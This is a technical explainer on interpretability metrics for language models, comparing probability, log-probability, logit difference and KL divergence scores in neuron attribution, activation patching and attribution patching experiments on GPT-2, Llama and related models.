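Yu and Ananiadou compared probability and log-probability directly. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use neither gradients nor repeated runs to score neurons. They run the model once and save the hidden states of the last token. For a neuron in layer l, they take the hidden state just before the MLP layer adds its output, add only this neuron's contribution, and translate both versions into probabilities with the model's output matrix:

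probability increase = P(answer | h + A + mv) − P(answer | h + A)

log-probability increase = ln P(answer | h + A + mv) − ln P(answer | h + A)

Here h is the hidden state entering the layer, A is the output of the layer's attention heads, m is the neuron's activation and v is its fixed output vector.

The second formula has an exact expansion, which shows what makes a neuron score high:

log-probability increase = the neuron's logit for the answer − ln(average of exp(the neuron's logit for each token))

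The average weights each token by its probability before the neuron's contribution. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit therefore scores zero. One that promotes the answer scores less if it also promotes the answer's strongest competitors. This is why Yu and Ananiadou reject scores computed from the neuron in isolation, such as the probability mv alone would assign to the answer.

They also wanted a score that is roughly additive, so that they could sum it over the neurons in a layer. In their figures for Llama-7B, the scores of whole MLP layers sum to 4.30 for capitals, and the scores of all individual neurons sum to 5.1. For languages the sums are 1.74 and 2.5, and for months 3.05 and 2.8. Across the six types of answer they studied, the neuron sum differs from the layer sum by 8 to 44 percent. Yang and colleagues nevertheless adopted the log-probability score for their editing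 method because it is roughly additive.

Much also cancels out in those sums, because many neurons lower the probability of the right answer while others raise it. For languages, the positive scores add up to 77.4, so the negative scores must add up to about −75.

### Ten neurons set to zero

To compare the scores, Yu and Ananiadou took questions from the dataset TriviaQA whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept sentences for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens and ranked above all other answers of the same type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

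For each sentence and each score, they set the parameters of the ten highest-ranked MLP neurons to zero and reran the model. Zeroing the neurons chosen by a better score should damage the answer more. They measured the damage by the answer's probability, log-probability and mean reciprocal rank. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer is the most likely token, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and they averaged it over all sentences.

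| Neurons set to zero | GPT2-large: mean reciprocal rank | Probability | Log-probability | Llama-7B: mean reciprocal rank | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Top ten by log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Top ten by probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
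| Top ten by log-probability of the neuron alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Top ten by size of activation | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

Zeroing the neurons with the highest log-probability increase does the most damage on all six measures. It also does more damage than zeroing neurons chosen by the other scores Yu and Ananiadou tested, such as the length of the neuron's output vector, which did not help identify useful neurons. Zeroing the most active neurons even made the answer more likely in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these neurons may promote tokens that compete with the right one.

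### Why probability increase favours the last layers

In Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the neurons with the largest probability increases are in layers 23 to 31. Those with the largest log-probability increases are in layers 17 to 31.

Differences and logarithms are guaranteed to rank components identically on a single prompt only if every component starts from the same probability. Here, the starting probability changes from layer to layer. For a neuron in layer 18, it is the probability of the answer according to the hidden state in layer 18, when the model has not finished computing the answer. For a neuron in layer 30, it is the probability in layer 30. Both scores therefore rank neurons within a layer in the same order, and can disagree only when comparing neurons from different layers.

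For a small push on the answer's log-odds from a starting probability p, the nonlinear softmax gives

probability increase ≈ p × (1 − p) × push

log-probability increase ≈ (1 − p) × push

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.001 in a middle layer and 0.20 in a late one, and one neuron in each layer adds 0.1 to its log-odds. The probability increases are about 0.0001 and 0.016, so the late neuron scores more than 150 times as high. The log-probability increases are much closer, at 0.10 and 0.08. A middle-layer neuron therefore has almost no chance of reaching the top ten when neurons are ranked by probability increase, however useful its contribution is.

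Yu and Ananiadou looked for this effect by drawing a straight line from the hidden state at the input of the first layer to the final hidden state. They divided the line into 60 equal steps and calculated the answer's probability at each of the 61 points. On average, the log-probability rises roughly linearly from point 0 to point 40 and more slowly after that, whereas the probability rises linearly between points 40 and 60. An equal step towards the final state therefore increases the log-probability by a similar amount anywhere in the first two thirds of the line, but increases the probability by a large amount only in the last third.

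The curve explains the direction of the bias but not the exact layers, because the model's own hidden states need not lie on the line and point 40 doesn't correspond to any particular layer. The logarithm is also biased, since it scores the same step lower near the end. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge this and suggest that a better score might reflect the contribution of the deepest layers more accurately.

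Both scores are also less reliable in the middle layers, because they translate unfinished hidden states into token probabilities with the matrix meant for the final one. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. After layer 5, direct translation ranked the correct next token first for 8.6 percent of tokens. A tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's hidden state, did so for 16.2 percent. The two methods agreed in the last layer. The low starting probabilities in middle layers could therefore be partly due to direct translation, which would put probability increase at a greater disadvantage than it should.

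The layer bias doesn't affect Dai and colleagues' results. They compare neurons in every layer against the same unmodified run, so measuring probability instead of log-probability can't by itself explain why most of the neurons they identified are near the top of BERT.

### A consistent but small advantage

In Llama-7B, the neurons chosen by log-probability increase reduce the answer's probability by 12.3 percentage points, and those chosen by probability increase reduce it by 11.5. In GPT2-large, the reductions are 3.7 and 3.4 points. Log-probability increase therefore selects neurons with a larger effect even when the damage is measured in probability, so its advantage doesn't come only from measuring damage in log-probability. In Llama-7B, the damage is 7 percent greater when measured by probability, 16 percent greater by mean reciprocal rank and 26 percent greater by log-probability.

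Yu and Ananiadou give no error bars. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the agreement across two models and three measures, although the measures aren't independent because they come from the same reruns. The comparison also covers only single-token answers of six types.

The rerun tests the ten neurons as a group. It doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate, because both scores ignore everything that happens after the neuron's own layer. A neuron in the last layer can affect the answer only through its direct contribution to the logits, but a neuron in layer 17 can also change what the next 14 layers do. Zeroing its parameters also removes it at every token of the prompt, not just the last. Some of the additional damage from zeroing the neurons chosen by log-probability increase may come from these later effects, which neither score measures.

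Such effects can be large. Yu and Ananiadou separately score what they call query neurons, which help to activate other neurons without necessarily promoting the answer themselves. Zeroing 1,000 of these in the shallower MLP layers lowered the answer's probability by 95 percent in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1 percent. The probability and log-probability increases alone would miss many query neurons.

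Yu and Ananiadou compared their method with other scores that need a single run. They acknowledge that they didn't compare it with gradient methods or causal mediation analysis. A later comparison in *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) provides little of the missing evidence. *NEAT* reuses the ten-neuron test for neurons related to hate speech, but on only ten sentences. Its own score adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of several words, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that promote hateful words from neurons that suppress them.

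For a smaller set of neurons, researchers can calculate the score by intervening on each one. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) examines neurons inside a preselected group of attention heads. It zeroes each neuron, reruns the model and records the average fall in the answer's log-probability. Comparing every neuron with the same clean run removes the layer bias, and the score includes effects on later layers. The paper compares this score with one for how well a neuron's activation alone indicates whether a prompt is about networks. The two scores can rank neurons differently because a neuron may respond reliably to a topic without affecting the answer.

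### A knockout that made the answer more likely

Dai and colleagues interpret the neurons they identify as places where a model stores facts. Balogh tested this in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used integrated gradients to find the top 20 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, then set them to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

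Many of the same neurons came up whatever the fact was, and eight were in the top 20 on 16 or more of the prompts. Balogh found that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and concludes that removing them lets information from the attention heads come through. In his view, integrated gradients find neurons that influence the answer, and researchers mistake these for neurons that store it.

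The rise is surprising because, by the formula, zeroing a single neuron with a positive exact score must lower the answer's probability. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by absolute score, which would put neurons that strongly lower the answer's probability at the top of the list, but the paper doesn't specify this. Alternatively, neurons may have different effects together than alone, a general problem that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises for all interventions on single components. In the last layer, however, neurons can't change one another's activations, and their outputs add up before the final rescaling and softmax. Ranking by absolute score therefore seems the more likely explanation. If so, the experiment mainly shows why the sign of a score matters.

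Balogh zeroed 20 neurons in a single layer, whereas Dai and colleagues selected about four from across all 12 layers after comparing several phrasings of a fact. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Neurons that recur on nearly every prompt are more like those Dai and colleagues found by activation alone. Yu and Ananiadou also saw the answer's probability rise after zeroing the most active neurons. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT, which can use the words on both sides of the blank.

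Experiments on larger models suggest the opposite. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. The researchers used integrated gradients to find neurons for each fact, then zeroed both sets on questions the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy before | After zeroing the selected neurons | After zeroing as many random neurons |
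|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 14.6% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 69.0% | 6.4% | 66.5% |

These models clearly depend on the selected neurons to answer the questions. But random neurons are a weak control, because many of them may do little on any given prompt. Zeroing neurons selected for unrelated facts would have been a stricter control, because it would show how much of the damage is specific to the fact.

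Even if removing neurons causes a large and specific drop in the answer's probability, they might only pass the fact on rather than store it. A small drop is equally ambiguous. In an early online discussion of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a sceptical reader objected that removing the neurons lowered the answer's probability by only about 40 percent, so they couldn't contain everything the model knew about the fact. Another participant replied that finding 40 percent would still be progress, but the share of probability lost doesn't measure the share of knowledge stored. Niu, Liu and colleagues raised a further doubt by using integrated gradients to find neurons for grammatical number, which isn't a fact about any subject.

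Copying activations between prompts tests storage more directly. If a few neurons store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, copying their activations into a prompt about another country should make "Paris" more likely there. Balogh tried this with his 20 neurons on five pairs of countries, and the probability of the copied answer changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He treats this as a consistency check because he tested only five pairs. The result also applies only to the last layer, and a fact retrieved by an earlier layer would already be in the hidden state by then.

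## Logit difference against probability in GPT-2 XL

The scores compared so far mostly measure the right answer alone, while the logit difference compares it with one wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda tested whether using probability or logit difference changes which parts of GPT-2 XL seem to recall a fact. They ran the same patching experiments with both scores and both kinds of corruption, so they could vary one choice at a time.

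### 145 pairs of facts

The dataset built for these experiments has 145 pairs of prompts and uses facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) is paired with "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt serves as the clean prompt in one experiment and as the corrupted prompt in another.

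GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0 percent on these prompts, compared with 27.0 percent on the prompts Meng and colleagues traced. (The paper's main text calls the 49.0 percent figure "accuracy", but its appendix describes it as the average probability of the correct token.) The right answer's logit is on average 6.85 higher than the logit of the other prompt's answer, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1.

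Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last subject token has more than four times the effect of the middle subject tokens by probability, but only about a fifth more by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the middle tokens have 1.3 times the effect of the last one by logit difference. Probability also favoured the last subject token in the experiments with other window sizes and with GPT-J.

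Part of the reason is that probability exaggerates the difference between large and small effects when the answer starts out unlikely. In a constructed example, the answer has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run. Restoring a middle token adds 2 to the answer's log-odds against all other tokens, which raises its probability to 0.07. Restoring the last token adds 4, which raises it to 0.36. The last token's effect is twice as large as the middle token's in log-odds, but almost six times as large in probability.

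The logit difference may also measure an effect at the middle tokens that probability doesn't. A patch there could make "football" less likely without making "baseball" more likely. The ratios can't distinguish the two explanations, but the log-probability of each answer would.

This weakens the claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues measured only the gain in probability, which explains some of the concentration they saw at that token. Their results still support the narrower claim that restoring the last subject token raises the probability of the right answer the most, but they are much weaker evidence that the middle tokens contribute little.

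The ratios don't refute the original claim either, because the claim concerns the middle layers and the sums also include the first few. Patching those early layers has large effects because the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task, so a ratio for the middle layers alone could differ. The ratio also depends on how the paper combines several middle tokens. If it adds their effects together, the last token could have a larger effect than any single middle token, even at a ratio of 0.77.

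### Why noise gives higher peaks

The corruption method affects the results as much as the metric does. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at the last subject token, corrupting the subject with noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the subject gave a peak that hardly stood out. The peak with noise was two to five times as high across window sizes, and it was higher whichever metric they used.

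Normalisation could explain some of this for the logit difference. Each prompt in a pair serves as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the average logit difference is 6.85 in the clean run and −6.85 after replacing the subject, a gap of 13.7. If noise only removed the preference between the two answers, the corrupted value would be 0 and the gap 6.85. A patch that adds 1 to the logit difference would then recover 15 percent of the gap under noise and 7 percent under replacement.

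The plain probability difference has no denominator, but replacing the athlete's name with another may still make recovery harder. In a run on "Don Shula", the unpatched components continue to promote "football", and the restored layers have to outweigh that effect. Noise does not introduce a competing athlete.

Zhang and Nanda suspect a more serious problem, which is that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it encountered in training. An embedding with heavy noise doesn't correspond to any word, so later components may respond to it in ways they never do on real text. In that case, a patch measures how the model recovers from an artificial disturbance as well as how it recalls the fact.

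They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified heads that attend to the right name from the last token and copy it, and other heads that direct them away from the repeated name. On 500 clean prompts, the copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John" and the heads attended to that name instead. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads put 0.26 of their attention on Mary and 0.21 on John.

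Divided attention isn't strong evidence by itself, because a head that works normally but lacks information about which name is repeated might also divide its attention. The restoring experiment provides stronger evidence. Restoring the heads that direct the copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (normalised recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise must have disturbed something that these heads don't control. One early head that helps with the task on ordinary prompts also appeared to be harmful under noise.

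Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't always give the higher peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. So no fixed correction would make tracing results from the two methods comparable. They advise replacing the subject where possible, and using noise when no similar subject has the right number of tokens.

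### A harmful head near the floor

Some components make the right answer less likely. In the name-completion task, attention heads 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) in GPT-2 Small do this. Restoring their clean activations should lower the probability of "Mary", but that probability may already be too low to fall much further.

After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the threshold for harmful heads at

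0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

The probability metric missed head 11.10, which scored −0.022. A head passes the threshold only if it removes about 90 percent of the probability that remains after the corruption, as head 10.7 did. The logit difference detected both heads.

Head 11.10 lowers the average remaining probability from about 0.03 to 0.008, a relative fall of 73 percent, or 1.32 nats in log-probability. A relative score could therefore detect the head's effect. The 73 percent is an approximation, because the average of the relative changes on 500 prompts can differ from the relative change in the average.

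However, dividing every head's average score by 0.03 wouldn't be enough. The average would become 10 percent, the standard deviation 50 percent and the threshold −90 percent, so a fall of 73 percent would still go undetected. The researcher would have to compute the ratio, or preferably its logarithm, on each prompt before averaging. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a strongly harmful head can stand out. Whether 11.10 would pass the threshold also depends on how widely the other heads' log-probability changes vary, which the published averages don't show.

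Ratio metrics again have the problem of tiny denominators. Zhang and Nanda also tried the two-term relative score of Stolfo and colleagues on arithmetic in GPT-J, and it gave an extremely pronounced peak when they corrupted the prompts by replacing the numbers. The term for the right answer usually dominated because it divides by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, which was tiny. When they corrupted the prompts with noise instead, that probability was larger and the effect was much weaker.

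The floor depends on how thoroughly the corruption removes the answer. Noise on the second "John" leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and both harmful heads then pass the threshold even when the metric is probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, although the logit difference could still detect them, and the same must happen with factual recall.

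A breaking experiment avoids the floor while still using probability as the score. The right name has an average probability of 0.48 in the clean run, so corrupting a harmful head can raise that average by up to 0.52. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring and leave the comparison with breaking to later work.

Overlooking a harmful component can make an explanation of the model look more complete than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers may seem to recover the model's full performance with only half of the helpful components if they also leave out the harmful ones. In an additive example, the helpful components contribute 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones contribute −2, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A set of components with only three fifths of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful contribution also reaches 3.

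### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components contribute additively to the logits. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but it can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

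Comparing two answers also removes effects that both share. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model say "Mary" but not choose her over John. Its contribution cancels in the logit difference, but it raises both the probability and the logit of "Mary" alone. The cancellation is an advantage only when studying the choice between names. A researcher who wants to know why the model names a person at all would miss the relevant component.

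The logit difference also changes gradually. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several scores for one patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. Near layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference produces a jump in probability, and from there the log-probability levels off although the logit difference can still grow. Someone who saw only the probability might conclude that one layer accounts for most of the effect.

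They summarise the scores in a table, which reads as follows:

| Score | Changes continuously | Follows confidence linearly | Separates the choice between answers from the type of answer | Can rise when a patch breaks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit of the right answer | Yes | Typically | Yes | Maybe |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not near a probability of 1 | No | No |
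| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy or rank | No | No | No | No |

The paper's text is more cautious than the table about the single logit. It warns that this score can pick up components that raise many logits together instead of separating one answer from others of its type. Subtracting the vocabulary-wide average from every logit reduces the problem, but a component that raises only the names' logits would still get a positive score.

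Other results from Zhang and Nanda also favour the logit difference, though less clearly. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, and earlier research had identified heads involved in this. When the researchers replaced the final digits of the first year, they found four of these heads using either the logit difference or the KL divergence, but only three using probability.

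The logit difference also detected head 10.4, which the other two scores did not. However, the researchers compared the summed logits of two groups of years that can differ in size, so 10.4 may change the score simply by raising every year's logit. If so, detecting it is not an advantage of the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several scores from the same model run, since the run itself takes nearly all the computation. They trust the result more when the scores agree. Accuracy can be suitable for testing a finished explanation, because researchers may specifically want to know whether the model answers correctly.

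### When a broken model scores well

The last column of the table gives the main objection to the logit difference. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model makes its predictions more even, which lowers the wrong answer's probability and so raises the logit difference.

The constructed Eiffel Tower example shows how large this effect can be. In the corrupted run, "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 and "Rome" 0.50, a logit difference of −3.22. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 gets the same probability, 0.00002. The logit difference is then 0 and the clean value is 2.48, so the normalised recovery is 3.22 / 5.70, or 56 percent. The useful patch that raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.20 recovered only 49 percent. Checking the log-probability of "Paris" separately exposes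 the problem, because it falls by 6.9 nats under the destructive patch and rises by 2.3 nats under the useful one.

Real patches rarely do this much damage, but milder damage is plausible. Restoring the middle of a name while the rest stays corrupted can produce a mixture that describes nobody. If this lowers the logit for "football", the logit difference rises without any recall of "baseball". This could partly explain why the middle subject tokens gain importance when Zhang and Nanda switch from probability to logit difference. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the ratio also falls with noise, which doesn't particularly favour the wrong answer.

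The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference measures only the selected logits. To see how much this can matter, suppose that "London" has a probability of 0.01 in the clean run of the same example, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.10 after the useful patch:

| Wrong answer | Logit difference, clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised recovery |
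|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2.48 | −3.22 | −0.41 | 49% |
| London | 4.09 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 17% |

Both rows use the same patch. It moves the model well away from "Rome" but also makes "London" more likely, perhaps because it promotes capitals in general. The component therefore seems to restore half of the fact when measured against "Rome", but only a sixth when measured against "London".

The choice of wrong answer for the logit difference is hardest to justify when the input is corrupted with noise, because the other prompt's answer may be an unlikely continuation in every run. Repeating the calculation with several wrong answers would show whether a component's rank depends on this choice, without running the model again.

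### KL divergence, without a chosen answer

The KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it also detects damage. The destructive patch above, which recovered 56 percent by logit difference, has a KL score of about −4.4 nats at best, so it takes the model much further from the clean output. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda mention the KL divergence as a remedy for the problem with harmful components. Any departure from the clean output increases it, so leaving out harmful components can't compensate for missing helpful ones.

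However, the score also responds to changes unrelated to the fact. It weights each token by its probability in the clean run. The right answer's probability averages 27 percent on Meng and colleagues' prompts, so at that average, other tokens would have 73 percent of the weight. A patch could then score well by restoring the model's usual preferences among words such as "the" and "a", without recovering the answer.

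It doesn't reliably find harmful components either. Zhang and Nanda corrupted different words in the name-completion prompts and recorded whether each score detected heads 10.7 and 11.10:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced with "Mary" | 10.7 only | Both | Both |
| Noise on the second "John" | Both | Both | Both |
| First "John" and "Mary" replaced | Neither | Both | Neither |
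| Noise on the first "John" and "Mary" | Neither | Both | Neither |

Only the logit difference detects both heads in every experiment. The paper doesn't explain why the KL divergence misses them in the last two. The choice of corrupted words also affects which helpful heads are detected. When the researchers corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", the logit difference detected all three copying heads, but when they corrupted the second "John", it detected only one. So whichever metric is used, a head may be missed because the two prompts don't differ in the information that head carries.

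The KL divergence is most useful where no single token counts as the answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, study how models follow instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas. They copy parts of an instruction-tuned Llama model into the base model it came from, and give both the same prompt. To find components that turn the instruction into output, they measure how close the patched model's next-token probabilities come to those of the tuned model. Because the tuned model has a divergence of zero from itself, their normalised score simplifies to

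recovery = 1 − D(patched base model) / D(base model)

If the divergence falls from 2.0 to 0.5 nats, for example, the recovery is 75 percent.

Sun and colleagues compared this score with another that needs no chosen answer, the similarity between the last hidden state and a direction associated with the instruction. They describe the patterns as qualitatively similar, which makes it less likely that their findings depend on the KL divergence. But they didn't compare it with the logit difference or apply it to factual recall, so their results don't show whether the KL divergence or the logit difference is better for tracing facts.

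### Estimating patches from gradients

Rerunning the model for every patch becomes impractical in a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed, estimates the results of all patches from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass. The backward pass computes how steeply the score changes with each activation in the corrupted run. For a restoring experiment, the estimate is

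estimated effect = sum over the numbers in the activation of (clean value − corrupted value) × slope of the score

Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times as fast as exact patching when applied to every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The method assumes that the metric's slope stays constant between the corrupted and clean values. He finds that it works fairly well for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as replacing a whole hidden state.

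This assumption fails when the score is saturated. As with single neurons, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about P × (1 − P) times as much, where P is here the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. This factor is close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. If P is 0.01 and a patch adds 4 to the log-odds, the estimated gain in probability is 0.04, while the actual gain is 0.35. An estimate in the breaking direction is also too small when the model is confident in the clean run, as with the neuron whose effect was estimated at 0.07 but was actually 0.48.

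On a single prompt, the factor is the same for every component, so it shrinks all the estimates without changing their order. Across prompts, it acts as a weight. A prompt where P is 0.50 counts about 25 times as much as one where P is 0.01, even if the component adds the same amount to the log-odds in both. The logit difference has no such factor, and Nanda recommends it partly because it is nearly linear in the final hidden state.

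Choosing a better score doesn't help when part of the model is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a slight change to its inputs hardly alters the attention weights, so the slope that attribution patching uses is close to zero. A full patch might still redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching often ranked such components far too low in Pythia-12B. Because only some heads are saturated, this changes the ranking even on a single prompt. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the model.

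AtP* also addresses components that promote the answer directly but suppress it through later layers. If the two contributions are 5.0 and −4.5, the true effect is 0.5, but a 10 percent error in the second can make the estimate almost zero. It computes the estimate repeatedly, each time ignoring the slopes through a different layer, and averages the absolute values, so the contributions are less likely to cancel every time.

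Sun and colleagues tested a similar approximation, which estimates the effect of replacing weights instead of activations. They compared the components it ranked highest with those ranked highest by exact replacement. About two thirds of the top 20 attention heads were the same. Of the top 1,000 neurons, 80 percent were the same in a model with 3 billion parameters, but 49 percent in one with 13 billion. For the larger model, ranking the neurons exactly took about 20 days of computing, while the estimate took 28 seconds.

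Nanda therefore uses the estimates to choose candidates for exact patching, as do Kramár and colleagues. Exact patching then rules out components that were ranked too high, but it doesn't test those that were ranked too low to be chosen. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to calculate how large any overlooked effect is likely to be.

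## Scoring several components changed together

Patching two components at once often changes a score by more or less than the sum of the changes from patching each one separately. Statisticians call the difference an interaction. It can mean that the components depend on each other inside the network, but it can also come entirely from the formula for the score.

### Two components that don't affect each other

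Suppose, in a constructed example, that the right answer has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run. Restoring component A adds 2 to its logit, restoring component B also adds 2, and restoring both adds 4. No other logit changes. Neither component affects what the other does, yet two of these three scores show an interaction:

| Score | A alone | B alone | Sum | A and B together | Interaction |
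|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.119 | 0.345 | +0.227 |
| Log-probability change | 1.94 | 1.94 | 3.88 | 3.57 | −0.31 |
| Change in log-odds against all other tokens | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The joint effect of A and B is almost three times the sum of their separate effects when measured by probability difference, so the two components seem to reinforce each other. They seem partly redundant, however, when the effects are measured by log-probability.

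The starting probability matters as well. If the answer starts at 0.50, the separate gains in probability add up to 0.76, but the joint gain is only 0.48 because a probability can't exceed 1, so the same two components look redundant. Log-probability always understates the joint effect of two such helpful components, since each further contribution raises it by less than the one before. Normalising doesn't help, because it divides every effect by the same gap.

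Medical researchers have the same problem when they test two treatments together. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a separate definition of interaction for each scale. If p is the response rate of patients who get both treatments, one of them or neither, the definitions are

on the difference scale: p(both) − p(A) − p(B) + p(neither)

on the ratio scale: p(both) × p(neither) / (p(A) × p(B))

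on the odds scale: odds ratio of both / (odds ratio of A × odds ratio of B)

Each odds ratio compares a group's odds with those of the patients who get neither treatment. A value of 0 on the difference scale, or 1 on either of the other two, means no interaction. The constructed example gives 0.227 on the difference scale and 0.74 and 1 on the other two. The −0.31 in the table is the logarithm of 0.74.

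*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. The algebra is short. Setting both interactions to "none" and combining the equations gives

(p(A) − p(neither)) × (p(B) − p(neither)) = 0

so at least one of the factors would have no effect on its own. A researcher who patches two components that each change the answer's probability will therefore always find an interaction by difference or by ratio.

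Components in a transformer contribute to the logits by addition, so zero interaction in logits is a sensible baseline for components that work separately. If B is in a later layer and reads A's output, they can interact in logits too, and that interaction reflects something the network does. Epidemiologists have less reason to prefer one scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

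*Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) found that papers often report too little for readers to judge interactions on both scales. For a pair of components on one prompt, readers can calculate all three versions from the answer's probability in four runs (neither component patched, only A, only B, and both).

### Restoring a window of layers

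Meng and colleagues restored MLP layers ten at a time. Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the resulting peak comes from restoring the layers jointly. They restored each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately at the last subject token and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For a window of five, for example, they compared the sum for layers 2 to 6 with the effect of restoring those five layers together. These are the results with Gaussian noise and the probability difference, the combination Meng and colleagues used:

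| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect, divided by peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The softmax could produce ratios of this size by itself. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.085 in the corrupted run, close to the average in Meng and colleagues' experiment, and ten independent layers each add 0.1 to its log-odds. Their separate gains in probability add up to 0.081, but their joint gain is 0.117, which is 1.44 times as large.

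However, the joint peak was typically at least 20 percent higher across the combinations of window size, score and corruption that Zhang and Nanda tried, including those scored by logit difference. The shape of the probability curve is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. They suggest two others, neither of which they tested. When only one layer is restored, the layers around it still add corrupted outputs, and restoring the whole window prevents that. Several layers may also perform a computation together that none of them can complete alone.

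In both cases, the score applies to the whole window. The peak around layer 17 in Meng and colleagues' results therefore doesn't show that layer 17 itself contributes most, and the single-layer effects have only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to patch single layers first and to use windows only when the individual effects are small.

### Components that need or replace each other

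The two toy circuits described earlier, in which component C needs both A and B or only one of them, are extreme cases of interaction. If the output is 1 when C works and 0 when it doesn't, the effects are:

| Circuit | Experiment | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C needs both | Restoring (gain) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C needs both | Breaking (loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
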